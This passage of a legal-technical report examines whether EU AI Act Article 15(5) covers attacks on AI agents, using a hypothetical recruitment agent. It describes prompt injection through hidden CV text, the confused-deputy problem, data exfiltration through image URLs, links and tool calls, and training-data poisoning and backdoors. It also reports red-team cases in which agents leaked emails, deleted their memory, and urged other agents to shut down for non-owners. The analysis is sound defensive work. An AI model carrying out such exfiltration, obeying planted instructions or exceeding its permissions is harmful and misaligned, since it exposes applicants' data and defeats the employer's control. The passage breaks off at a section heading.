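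Hidden keywords contain no instruction, so they fall outside the draft's definition of indirect prompt injection, but they are still inputs designed to mislead the model. The Act's phrase clearly covers them if the skills are invented. If the applicant has the skills, the model's score may be right, and it is harder to identify the mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing detectors that look mainly for explicit instructions, and the detectors caught only 7% and 5% of the manipulated CVs. A provider that tests only for hidden commands would miss hidden keywords, which are the trick applicants use most.

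"Model flaws" might cover injection as well, since the attack exploits a model's inability to tell instructions from data. But a provider could argue that a trait shared by all language models is not a flaw in its particular model. Other labels can also apply, depending on the attacker's aim. An injection that extracts other applicants' files is also a confidentiality attack, and one that plants a false note in the agent's memory resembles poisoning.

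The general duty in the Article's first sentence avoids most of these puzzles because it applies whatever the attack is called. The provider chose to let the model read strangers' documents and act on the result, and that combination is a feature of its own product, even if the underlying weakness is common to language models. The first sentence is therefore probably enough by itself, and a provider has little to gain from arguing that the attack is missing from the list.

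The provider still gets more guidance if CEN-CENELEC classifies prompt injection as a form of model evasion than if it classifies injection only as a threat to generative models. The clause on model evasion is detailed and runs to about two pages, while the clause on generative models is much shorter.

### What would settle the question

The finished standard could settle most of it in practice, and would give authorities and providers a common text to work from. Annex ZA of the draft describes how its clauses relate to the Act's requirements. If the final version ties measures against indirect prompt injection to Article 15(5), and the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, providers that apply those measures will have a presumption of conformity for this attack.

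The Commission could do much the same with one sentence in guidelines on Article 15, confirming that inputs designed to cause a mistake include instructions hidden in content. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and a judgment is probably years away.

The legislators could also add prompt injection to the list. That would be the cleanest solution, but they did not do so in the July 2026 amendment.

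## Misuse of the agent's own tools and permissions

An instruction hidden in a CV can do little harm if the agent only writes summaries, but far more if it also updates the applicant database and sends email from the employer's account. The attacker does not have to break into the database or the email account, because the scaffold makes each call with its own valid login and both systems accept it. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities", but a provider could argue that nobody exploited one, since the agent did only what it had permission to do.

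### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how a compiler, a program that translates source code, destroyed its company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term that David C now applies to language models.

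The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not for whom it was writing. The same gap exists with agents. OWASP, a non-profit whose ranked lists of security risks many developers follow, uses the term confused deputy for an agent that has "higher privileges than the user" and is tricked, according to a definition quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions. For example, a job applicant has no access to the employer's database, but the recruitment agent can read every application in it. If text in a CV gets the agent to look up a rival's file, the database returns the file because the request is valid and comes from an authorised account.

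Hardy's compiler is fairly easy to repair, because a programmer can make it use the user's own rights whenever it opens a file the user has named. An agent, however, generates each call from a context window that may hold the recruiter's request and eighty applicants' documents at once, and the scaffold cannot determine from the call itself which of them prompted it.

### How allowed actions become harmful

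The simplest problem is that an agent has more rights than its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as "the vulnerability that enables damaging actions" when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 edition gives three main causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The recruitment agent has too much functionality if its email tool can also delete messages. It has too many permissions if its database account can edit records it only needs to read, and too much autonomy if it can reject applicants without anyone's approval.

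An agent's excess permissions may not show in its list of tools. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes an agent that can use only a calendar tool, but the tool logs in with a digital key to the user's whole Google account. A provider that reviewed only the tool descriptions would miss this wider access.

Even narrow permissions can cause harm when an agent combines them. A recruiter might want the agent to find a candidate's file, summarise it and email the summary, but the same three steps leak personal data if the summary goes to a stranger. Access controls usually check each call separately, so an agent allowed to make all three calls can also make them in sequence. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a security vendor's guide, therefore recommends monitoring sequences of calls as well as single ones.

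Misuse can also spread from one tool to another, because the output of one call becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose the recruitment agent copies a line from a CV into the notes field of the applicant database, and the line contains an instruction. A week later, another recruiter asks for interview slots. The agent loads the notes, and the instruction influences what it does with the calendar, although the applicant only had access to an upload page. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* mentions a similar problem with credentials, where agents store login or session data that can be misused in a later session.

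### Strangers who simply asked

The best-known test of agents with wide permissions is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). It studied six agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Each had a virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat platform Discord, and could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and had authority over it. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, mostly by talking to them and with hardly any technical tricks, and caused at least ten serious security breaches.

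Many breaches began with a request from someone who was not the agent's owner. Two agents listed, created and transferred files for people with no authority over them, as long as the request did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent named Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated messages. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from its owner's mailbox, but disclosed the number, along with bank details, when the same person asked for the whole email.

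A researcher tried to impersonate the owner of an AI agent called Ash by changing his Discord display name to the owner's. Ash checked his permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. There Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave him administrative access.

In the clearest case of spread between agents, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked. This gave the second agent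 access to the researcher's instructions through a source it had reason to trust.

Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of fake system messages and authority tags, and another refused to forge an email's sender. One agent refused to edit stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the mail server and could probably have done so. The model's own behaviour prevented the edit, rather than its permissions, and such behaviour is hard to rely on. The two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. The agent that refused then warned the other, which adopted the more cautious policy, so contact between agents can also spread safer behaviour.

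Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. They also used early-stage software and gave their agents far more access than any sensible employer would. A commercial recruitment agent should not have command-line access, but it will have an inbox that strangers can write to, which was all the email disclosures required. Shapira and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to agents having no reliable way to distinguish the people they serve from others who talk to them, so they tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent or insistent.

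### Where permissions fit among the attacks

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security, covering 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. It sorts attacks into six classes according to what the attacker can reach.

| Attack class | What the attacker can reach | Example for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Material outside the agent | An instruction hidden in a CV |
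| Malicious data injection | Material outside the agent | A false contact address for a referee, with no instruction |
| Tool poisoning and manipulation | Tools outside the agent | An instruction in the description of a calendar tool |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's input | Text added to a recruiter's request |
| Model poisoning | The agent's internal parts | A hidden trigger in the language model |
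| Memory poisoning | The agent's internal parts | A false note about what the employer prefers |

Kim and colleagues treat an agent's permissions as design choices. They separate choices that give attackers more ways in from choices that make the consequences worse. Reading untrusted material, keeping a memory and adding tools create more ways in, while access to sensitive data and the power to change things mainly affect how much damage follows. They describe failures as a cascade in which hostile material gets in, the model follows the wrong instruction or passes data where it should not go, and the result is a leak, an unauthorised action or a large bill.

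A provider's lawyer could use this distinction to argue that the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow stray instructions, and that broad permissions only increase the damage an attack can do. OWASP, however, defines excessive agency itself as a vulnerability. Neither source is an interpretation of the AI Act.

The literature is growing quickly. A review from November 2026, confusingly also called *Agents of Chaos* (2026), catalogues 284 attacks and 452 safeguards.

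### What the OWASP rankings can show

One of the two OWASP lists that cover this kind of misuse is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies (OWASP, 2025). Its first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals. The second is tool misuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as an agent misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. The third is identity and privilege abuse, which covers access that an agent inherits, escalates or leaks. Giskard (2025), a testing company, gives the full list, which also includes cascading failures and insecure communication between agents. Article 15(5) does not name any of these problems.

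The other list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, is older and covers software in which a language model is one component. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in its August 2026 edition. Unbounded consumption, in which attackers run up a system's computing costs, rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list.

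For the 2026 ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote among practitioners for the rest. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the two matched more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk. That match makes excessive agency's third place more convincing than a vote alone would.

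Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies defending hard against it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any risk with few recorded cases. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data.

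A provider cannot use a ranking of this kind to estimate how likely an attack on its agent is. The ranking does not relate the number of incidents to the number of systems in use, and public databases probably omit many relevant incidents. For example, an employer whose agent favoured one applicant may never find out, and would have little reason to publish the case if it did. The category of excessive agency also includes unintended damage, whereas Article 15(5) covers only attacks by outsiders.

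The lists are more useful as evidence of what the industry already knows. Article 9 requires providers to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and a provider that sells an agent in December 2027 can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk of excessive permissions. However, the 2026 list does not explain how to turn that knowledge into compliance. OWASP maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, but not to the AI Act or the draft standard.

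### The recruitment agent's email and database rights

According to Nannini and colleagues' survey of common types of agent, a recruitment agent typically connects to applicant-tracking software, a calendar, email and the employer's internal personnel database. That database may hold every employee's file. The table separates the rights the agent needs for its job from those it might have only because somebody connected it using an account with broad permissions.

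| Right | Does the job require it? | What an outsider could get the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read applications for the current vacancy | Yes | Put a rival's details in a message |
| Read employees' files | Rarely | Disclose salaries or home addresses |
| Change an applicant's status | Probably | Mark a rival as withdrawn |
| Delete records | No | Remove a rival's application |
| Email applicants | Yes | Send a rival a false rejection |
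| Email any address | No | Send spam in the employer's name |

Removing the unnecessary rights would prevent some of the worst outcomes but not all of them, and it has drawbacks. The agent could still send a false rejection to the best candidate, because it must have the right to message applicants. The message would go to an address in the applicant database and look like dozens of genuine messages sent on the same day.

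Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list and works for a security company, recommends giving agents read-only tools and running their requests under the user's own limited identity. The second measure applies the fix for Hardy's compiler to agents. It would help if the agent had more access than the recruiter, but a recruiter can usually read every application and write to every applicant. An attacker who steers the agent under her identity would therefore still have the access needed to harm a rival.

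### Whether permission rules out a vulnerability

In Article 15(5), "unauthorised" describes the third party, not the agent's action. The employer authorised the agent to change the status of applications, but it never authorised an applicant to decide which ones. The provider therefore cannot rule out a vulnerability by arguing that the agent used a valid login and acted within its permissions. It still has to show that the applicant did not exploit a weakness.

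The AI Act does not define "vulnerability", but the Cyber Resilience Act defines it as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition does not automatically apply to the AI Act, but a court would probably consider it because both laws cover the security of digital products. "Susceptibility" fits an agent that carries out strangers' requests. Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, also treated excessive freedom as a defect when he discussed agents that had broken into companies. He described the loopholes that agents exploit as overly flexible instructions from people, according to Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026).

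The stronger objection is that if every permission a hijacked agent could misuse is a vulnerability, then so is every useful tool, and no agent could comply. The system's intended purpose offers a sensible limit. A permission that the purpose does not require, such as deleting records, is a weakness that the provider could have removed, and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design first. When the purpose does require a permission, the weakness would be letting strangers' text control its use without any check, not the permission itself. The provider must then justify any risk that remains after reasonable checks as acceptable.

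Requests from the employer's own staff probably fall outside the Article, whatever the agent's permissions, so if a manager uses the agent to find out a colleague's salary, that is a data protection problem. An applicant who asks the agent who else is on the shortlist is a third party, even if the request involves no deception. If the instruction comes from another company's agent, whether the Article applies depends on whether an outsider is using that agent or has compromised it.

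### Access control and the draft standard

The draft standard may not cover which accounts can read which records, because that is ordinary access control. Nannini and colleagues interpret its scope more broadly and say it addresses the threats that tool use creates, including where in the system a provider should enforce privileges. They could not cite the draft's clauses, so their account is only moderate evidence of what the final requirements will be.

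Even if the standard leaves access rights out, the first sentence of Article 15(5) still covers them, because it does not distinguish conventional weaknesses from AI-specific ones. The provider would then have to show that it complies on access rights without relying on the standard. A short record matching each right to the function that needs it would be a good start. Because the employer controls those rights, it is harder to say who must keep the record up to date.

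CEN-CENELEC could settle most of this in practice by including one worked example in the finished standard. The example would specify that a tool permission counts as a vulnerability if the intended purpose does not require it, even if no attacker has bypassed any access control. The Commission could put the same example in guidelines on Article 15. Otherwise, a market surveillance authority will probably be the first to decide the question, when it investigates an incident in which the logs show only authorised calls.

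## Data leaving through what the agent generates

An applicant who gets the recruitment agent to open a rival's file still has to get the data out of the employer's systems, and the agent's own output can carry it. Security engineers call this unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider exfiltration. Article 15(5) lists "confidentiality attacks", but the draft standard illustrates the term with secrets about the model and its instructions, so a provider might conclude that the term does not cover the contents of a connected mailbox or applicant database.

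### How output carries data out

Images are the least visible channel. Many chat windows and email programs load pictures automatically. If the model generates an image's web address in the right format, the program requests the image from the server at that address, and whoever runs the server can record the full address. For example, hidden text in a CV could get the agent to add a rival applicant's phone number to the end of an image address. When the recruiter opens the agent's report, the program sends the number to the server, and the recruiter sees a tiny picture or nothing.

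| What the agent generates | What sends the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An image address | The recruiter's program loads the image | A report with an invisible image in it |
| A link | The recruiter clicks on it | A "full profile" link with a rival's details in the address |
| Inputs to a tool | The scaffold runs the tool | A web search with salary figures in the query |
| A message | The mail server delivers it | An interview invitation with someone else's CV pasted below |
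| Program code | A computer runs it | A script that formats the shortlist and also uploads it |

The table is incomplete. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the possible channels "almost limitless" because any tool that can make a web request can carry data out (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

Tools that seem only to read data can also leak it. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a September 2025 demonstration against Notion, a shared-document app, in which white text in a PDF got Notion's agent to collect client names and revenue figures and put them into a web search. A developer might class search as read-only because it changes none of the user's files, but the query still goes to an outside service. Following Steve Wilson's advice to give agents read-only tools therefore protects records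 from alteration but not necessarily from disclosure.

### Why a filter can miss the data

Scanning everything the agent generates for secrets can catch a password or bank card number in plain text, but an attacker can have the agent encode the data first so that it no longer matches the scanner's patterns. Scanning can also miss a leak through generated code, because the code may contain only a command to read a file and send it somewhere. The file's contents appear only when the code runs.

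An attacker can also split the data into small pieces. Anthropic's Claude has a tool for opening web pages, and Anthropic had restricted it to addresses from a few sources, including links on pages the tool had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a website whose links Claude could follow to spell out information letter by letter. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer, although a filter could not recognise personal data from a single letter. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and stopped the tool from following such links.

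An agent can also leak files without reproducing their text in its output. In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without approval, and that images in those emails could leak download links to the user's files. The links required no further login, so an attacker could download the files.

Checking where data are going works better than checking what they look like, but lists of approved destinations have gaps too. Willison gives two examples:

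- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, one of which was Anthropic's own. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could have the agent upload files there, to the attacker's account.
- Salesforce's sales agent read enquiries from a public web form, much as a recruitment agent reads applications. Salesforce blocked images from unapproved domains, but one approved domain had expired. Researchers registered it and received the leaked customer data. Salesforce then corrected the list and restricted the links its agent could generate.

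Leaks from the recruitment agent are also hard to filter, because applicants' data do not look secret. Many of the agent's legitimate messages contain names, phone numbers and job histories. To catch a leak, a filter would have to check whose details a message contains and whether the recipient should have them.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

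- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it reads no untrusted content, an outsider cannot plant instructions for it, and if it cannot send data out, whatever it collects stays inside. Removing any one of the three therefore blocks this kind of theft, even if the model follows every hidden instruction it reads. Some design rules for agents, such as Meta's "Rule of Two", use similar reasoning.

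Software companies have typically fixed these flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves, which is usually the easiest part of the attack to remove. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it because the limits appear to be fixed rules that do not depend on an AI system's judgement. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can still affect the accuracy of answers in this mode. Similar limits on the recruitment agent would protect applicants' files, but hidden instructions could still affect how it ranks applicants.

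The recruitment agent meets all three conditions by design. It has to read strangers' CVs and the applicant database, so the provider would have to restrict how it can send data out. Allowing email only to addresses in the applicant database is not enough, because an attacker who has applied for the job is in that database. The provider would also have to control what the messages contain, perhaps with fixed templates in which the agent fills in only the recipient's name and the interview time. Finally, the provider would need to restrict web browsing and automatic image loading.

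Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect, for example, 95% of attacks, because a determined attacker will look for the other 5%. Anthropic has some evidence that detection can do better, from a test it commissioned in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in the automatic mode of its coding agent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. The test covered only 72 scenarios, none written by attackers who had months to study a particular employer's agent.

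### EchoLeak, Antigravity and a case from 2026

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could exploit it by sending one specially written email, without the victim clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the email got past both Microsoft's detector for injected instructions and its safeguard against dangerous links. The data at risk included chat histories and internal documents.

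The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). It became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the main public catalogue of software flaws. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it.

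The other case, from November 2025, concerns Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent steal login credentials and code through its browser. Two restrictions failed to prevent this. Antigravity blocked direct access to the credentials file, but the agent read it through the command line. The browser's default list of approved sites included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests, so an attacker could use it to collect the stolen data.

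Google does not appear to have published a CVE number or severity score for this finding. It warned users about the risk in a disclaimer and listed data exfiltration as a known issue that it was working to fix. The fix was evidently still incomplete in June 2026, when *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another way to steal data through Antigravity, using images in the chat.

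Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that could expose emails, meeting details, files and login codes after a single click on a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so ordinary phishing filters would probably not have flagged it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and mitigated it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, both lower than EchoLeak's score.

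SearchLeak made data theft possible by combining a prompt injection with two conventional web security flaws. The draft standard covers only AI-specific security, so a provider that relied on it alone could overlook the two web flaws.

A finding from October 2026 may be more serious. According to *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ClawBeat, researchers at Zenity attacked one public agent on Amazon's platform for company agents. Through it, they could reach every other agent on that platform in the same customer account and region, including private conversations and stored credentials.

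### Demonstrations and actual thefts

Researchers found all of these flaws, and none is known to have been used in a criminal theft. The clearest real attack in 2026 began with the AI bot that sorted bug reports for Cline, a coding tool. On 9 February, a researcher disclosed that outsiders could hijack the bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts how an unknown attacker used the same flaw eight days later to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. Cline's advisory, excerpted by the AI Incident Database, attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. The attacker therefore obtained a credential, which is not the same as stealing users' personal data.

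Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent in September 2026. The agent logged in to a system, found vulnerabilities, changed personal data and accessed invoices. It appears to have been the attacker's own tool rather than a hijacked agent belonging to the victim (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*).

Google looked for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. It found no particularly sophisticated attacks, but malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, SecurityWeek reports. Google concluded that attackers were not yet using researchers' methods on a large scale. This should reassure employers only mildly, because the archive does not contain private emails or uploaded CVs. Victims may also never notice data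 being stolen when an image loads.

### Whether this is a confidentiality attack

There is a reasonable case for a narrow reading. The draft standard's definition refers to the confidentiality "of an AI system", and its examples all concern the model and its instructions. An applicant database belongs to the employer and may be older than the agent. Protecting databases is also normally part of conventional cybersecurity, which the draft excludes.

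The wider reading is stronger. CEN-CENELEC introduces the examples with "for instance", so they do not limit the definition. It defines confidentiality broadly, as information not being disclosed to unauthorised people, organisations or processes. It adds in a note that confidentiality attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", which describes a leak through an image URL or email quite well.

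The draft's term "inference data" also helps, because it means data given to a model while it is operating, including user inputs and contextual information. A CV becomes inference data when the scaffold loads it into the context window, wherever the original is stored. This argument is weaker for a leaked download link, since the model may never have processed the file. But the link is also confidential information, and disclosing it gives the attacker the file.

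The narrow reading would protect a company's prompt more carefully than a person's data, which would be strange for a law meant to protect fundamental rights. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud sent some users' AI agents error messages that requested the agents' operating instructions along with the user's login name, email address and IP address. Alibaba described this as a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop, and there is no sign that any agent complied, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). If a criminal sent the same message and an agent answered it, the narrow reading would treat the loss of the instructions as a confidentiality attack but not the loss of the user's personal details.

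Even on the narrow reading, the general duty in Article 15(5) would usually apply, so the label given to the leak matters mainly for testing. A provider that reads the draft's confidentiality testing clause narrowly could pass by testing only whether an attacker can reconstruct the training data, without checking whether the agent will email out the applicant database.

Annex D of the standard, the binding list of AI-specific assets, would be a good place to settle this. If the final version includes data that a system can access during use, providers will have to consider those data when assessing threats. CEN-CENELEC already has a suitable term, "exposure-restricted data", for data that pose an unacceptable risk if unauthorised parties see them. It could also add theft from connected sources to its examples of confidentiality attacks. Without such a change, the Commission could give a practical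 answer in guidelines.

### What data protection law adds

The AI Act leaves most regulation of personal data to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. Under the GDPR, the employer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use applicants' data. A provider that runs the agent on the employer's behalf is normally a processor. Both must take appropriate technical and organisational security measures, whether or not a leak counts as a confidentiality attack under the AI Act. Applicants can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR, a right the AI Act does not create.

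The GDPR also covers leaks that involve no attacker. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a 2025 incident in which a startup's agent accidentally sent an outsider confidential information about a possible company acquisition. If the recruitment agent accidentally sent an applicant's file to the wrong person, Article 15(5) would probably not apply because no outsider had interfered, but the employer would still have to handle a personal data breach.

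Before using the agent, the employer may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions and security information for this. Gardhouse and colleagues object that such assessments assume fairly stable data processing, but it is hard to predict what data an agent will use and why. How data could leave through the agent is easier to assess in advance. The employer can ask which addresses the agent can contact, who can receive its messages and whether its reports load images.

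The GDPR as adopted in 2016 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must do this without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, the controller must generally also tell the people affected without undue delay. A processor that discovers a breach must inform the controller. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring controllers to notify the authority only when the risk is high.

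The deadline starts when the employer becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the data have left. If the agent keeps no record of its tool calls and outgoing requests, the employer may be unable to tell which applicants to warn. The provider is usually best placed to build in this logging, which would also help it meet the duty to "detect" attacks under Article 15(5).

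## Tampering with models, data, tools and packages

An attacker can manipulate the recruitment agent before it opens a CV by tampering with one of its components. This can influence every task that uses that component. Article 15(5) lists two such attacks, data poisoning and model poisoning, but ties both to training, which for many agents ended before the provider started work on them.

Agents keep loading new components after training. According to Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), attackers can now target what an agent picks up while it runs, such as memories and tools, as well as what developers assembled in advance. If the Act's two terms apply only up to the end of training, they don't cover this later part of the supply chain.

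### Training data and the 250-document study

The recruitment agent's language model was trained on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes web pages could have contributed to its training data. An attacker who does this usually wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).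 They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

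The result has limits. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish because gibberish is easy to measure, but it would not help an applicant get a job. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data, and that the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

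### A backdoor that survived post-training

A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, fills part of this gap. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that contained 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a single memorised command allows many different attacks.

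Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. They ran each agent 32 times on every test request and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared in at least one run. For the largest agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare characters. For the smallest agent, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%.

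A buyer would have had little chance of noticing the poisoning, because the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability and, without a trigger, produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned documents were also hard to spot, since the most effective ones looked like ordinary manuals or software change notes and stated the false rule as fact. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the rule were much less effective, with a success rate of 3.2% for the file path on the largest agent.

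However, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the largest agent still produced the command for 1.4% of requests with the rare characters, but this figure comes from a single training run. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. A reliable backdoor that makes an agent act therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents, at least in models of this size.

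An attacker targeting the recruitment agent might publish thousands of pages claiming that a certain certificate identifies the best applicants, and then sell the certificate. The trigger would be an ordinary line in a CV. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command and leave open whether subtler behaviour would also persist.

### Downloaded models and fine-tuning

A provider that downloads a finished model has to trust its publisher, who can train a backdoor into the model without having to get documents into a web crawl. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies this threat for software-engineering agents. It examines whether an attacker can train the model further before release to make the backdoor more likely to survive the provider's own training.

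A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. CEN-CENELEC define this separately as a "model deserialization attack". A provider can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher announced. This shows whether someone changed the file after publication, but not whether the publisher put a backdoor in it. A provider that uses a hosted model avoids the risk of malicious files but has no model file to inspect.

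Many providers also fine-tune a model by training it a little further on their own examples. For the recruitment agent, these might be past hiring decisions or sample rankings written by contractors, any of whom could add bad ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

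The agent's provider has the most control at the fine-tuning stage, because it holds the whole data set and can record who supplied each example. It should use that control before training starts. The models Souly and colleagues poisoned still behaved normally on requests without the trigger, so a standard test after training would probably have missed the poisoning.

### Retrieval stores and long-term memory

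A retrieval store is the collection of documents that an agent searches. The recruitment agent's store might contain job descriptions, hiring policies and CVs from earlier rounds, so former applicants would have written part of it. A poisoned document can contain hidden instructions, but a forged policy note claiming that the company prefers candidates from a particular agency could also mislead the agent. The agent might retrieve that note every time a recruiter asks about a similar vacancy.

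The resulting shortlist would look plausible. To find the cause, the provider needs a log of which documents the agent retrieved for each ranking and a record of who added them.

Long-term memory is riskier in one respect, because the agent writes it itself. When the agent summarises a stranger's email in a note, the claim in that email becomes part of the agent's own records. Unless the scaffold also stores the origin of each note, neither the model nor a recruiter can later tell that the claim came from an outsider. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment with OpenClaw agents, a researcher influenced one agent through a link in its memory to a document that he could still edit. Nannini and colleagues report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists data poisoning through memory among the threats to autonomous agents.

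### A tool server that copied every email

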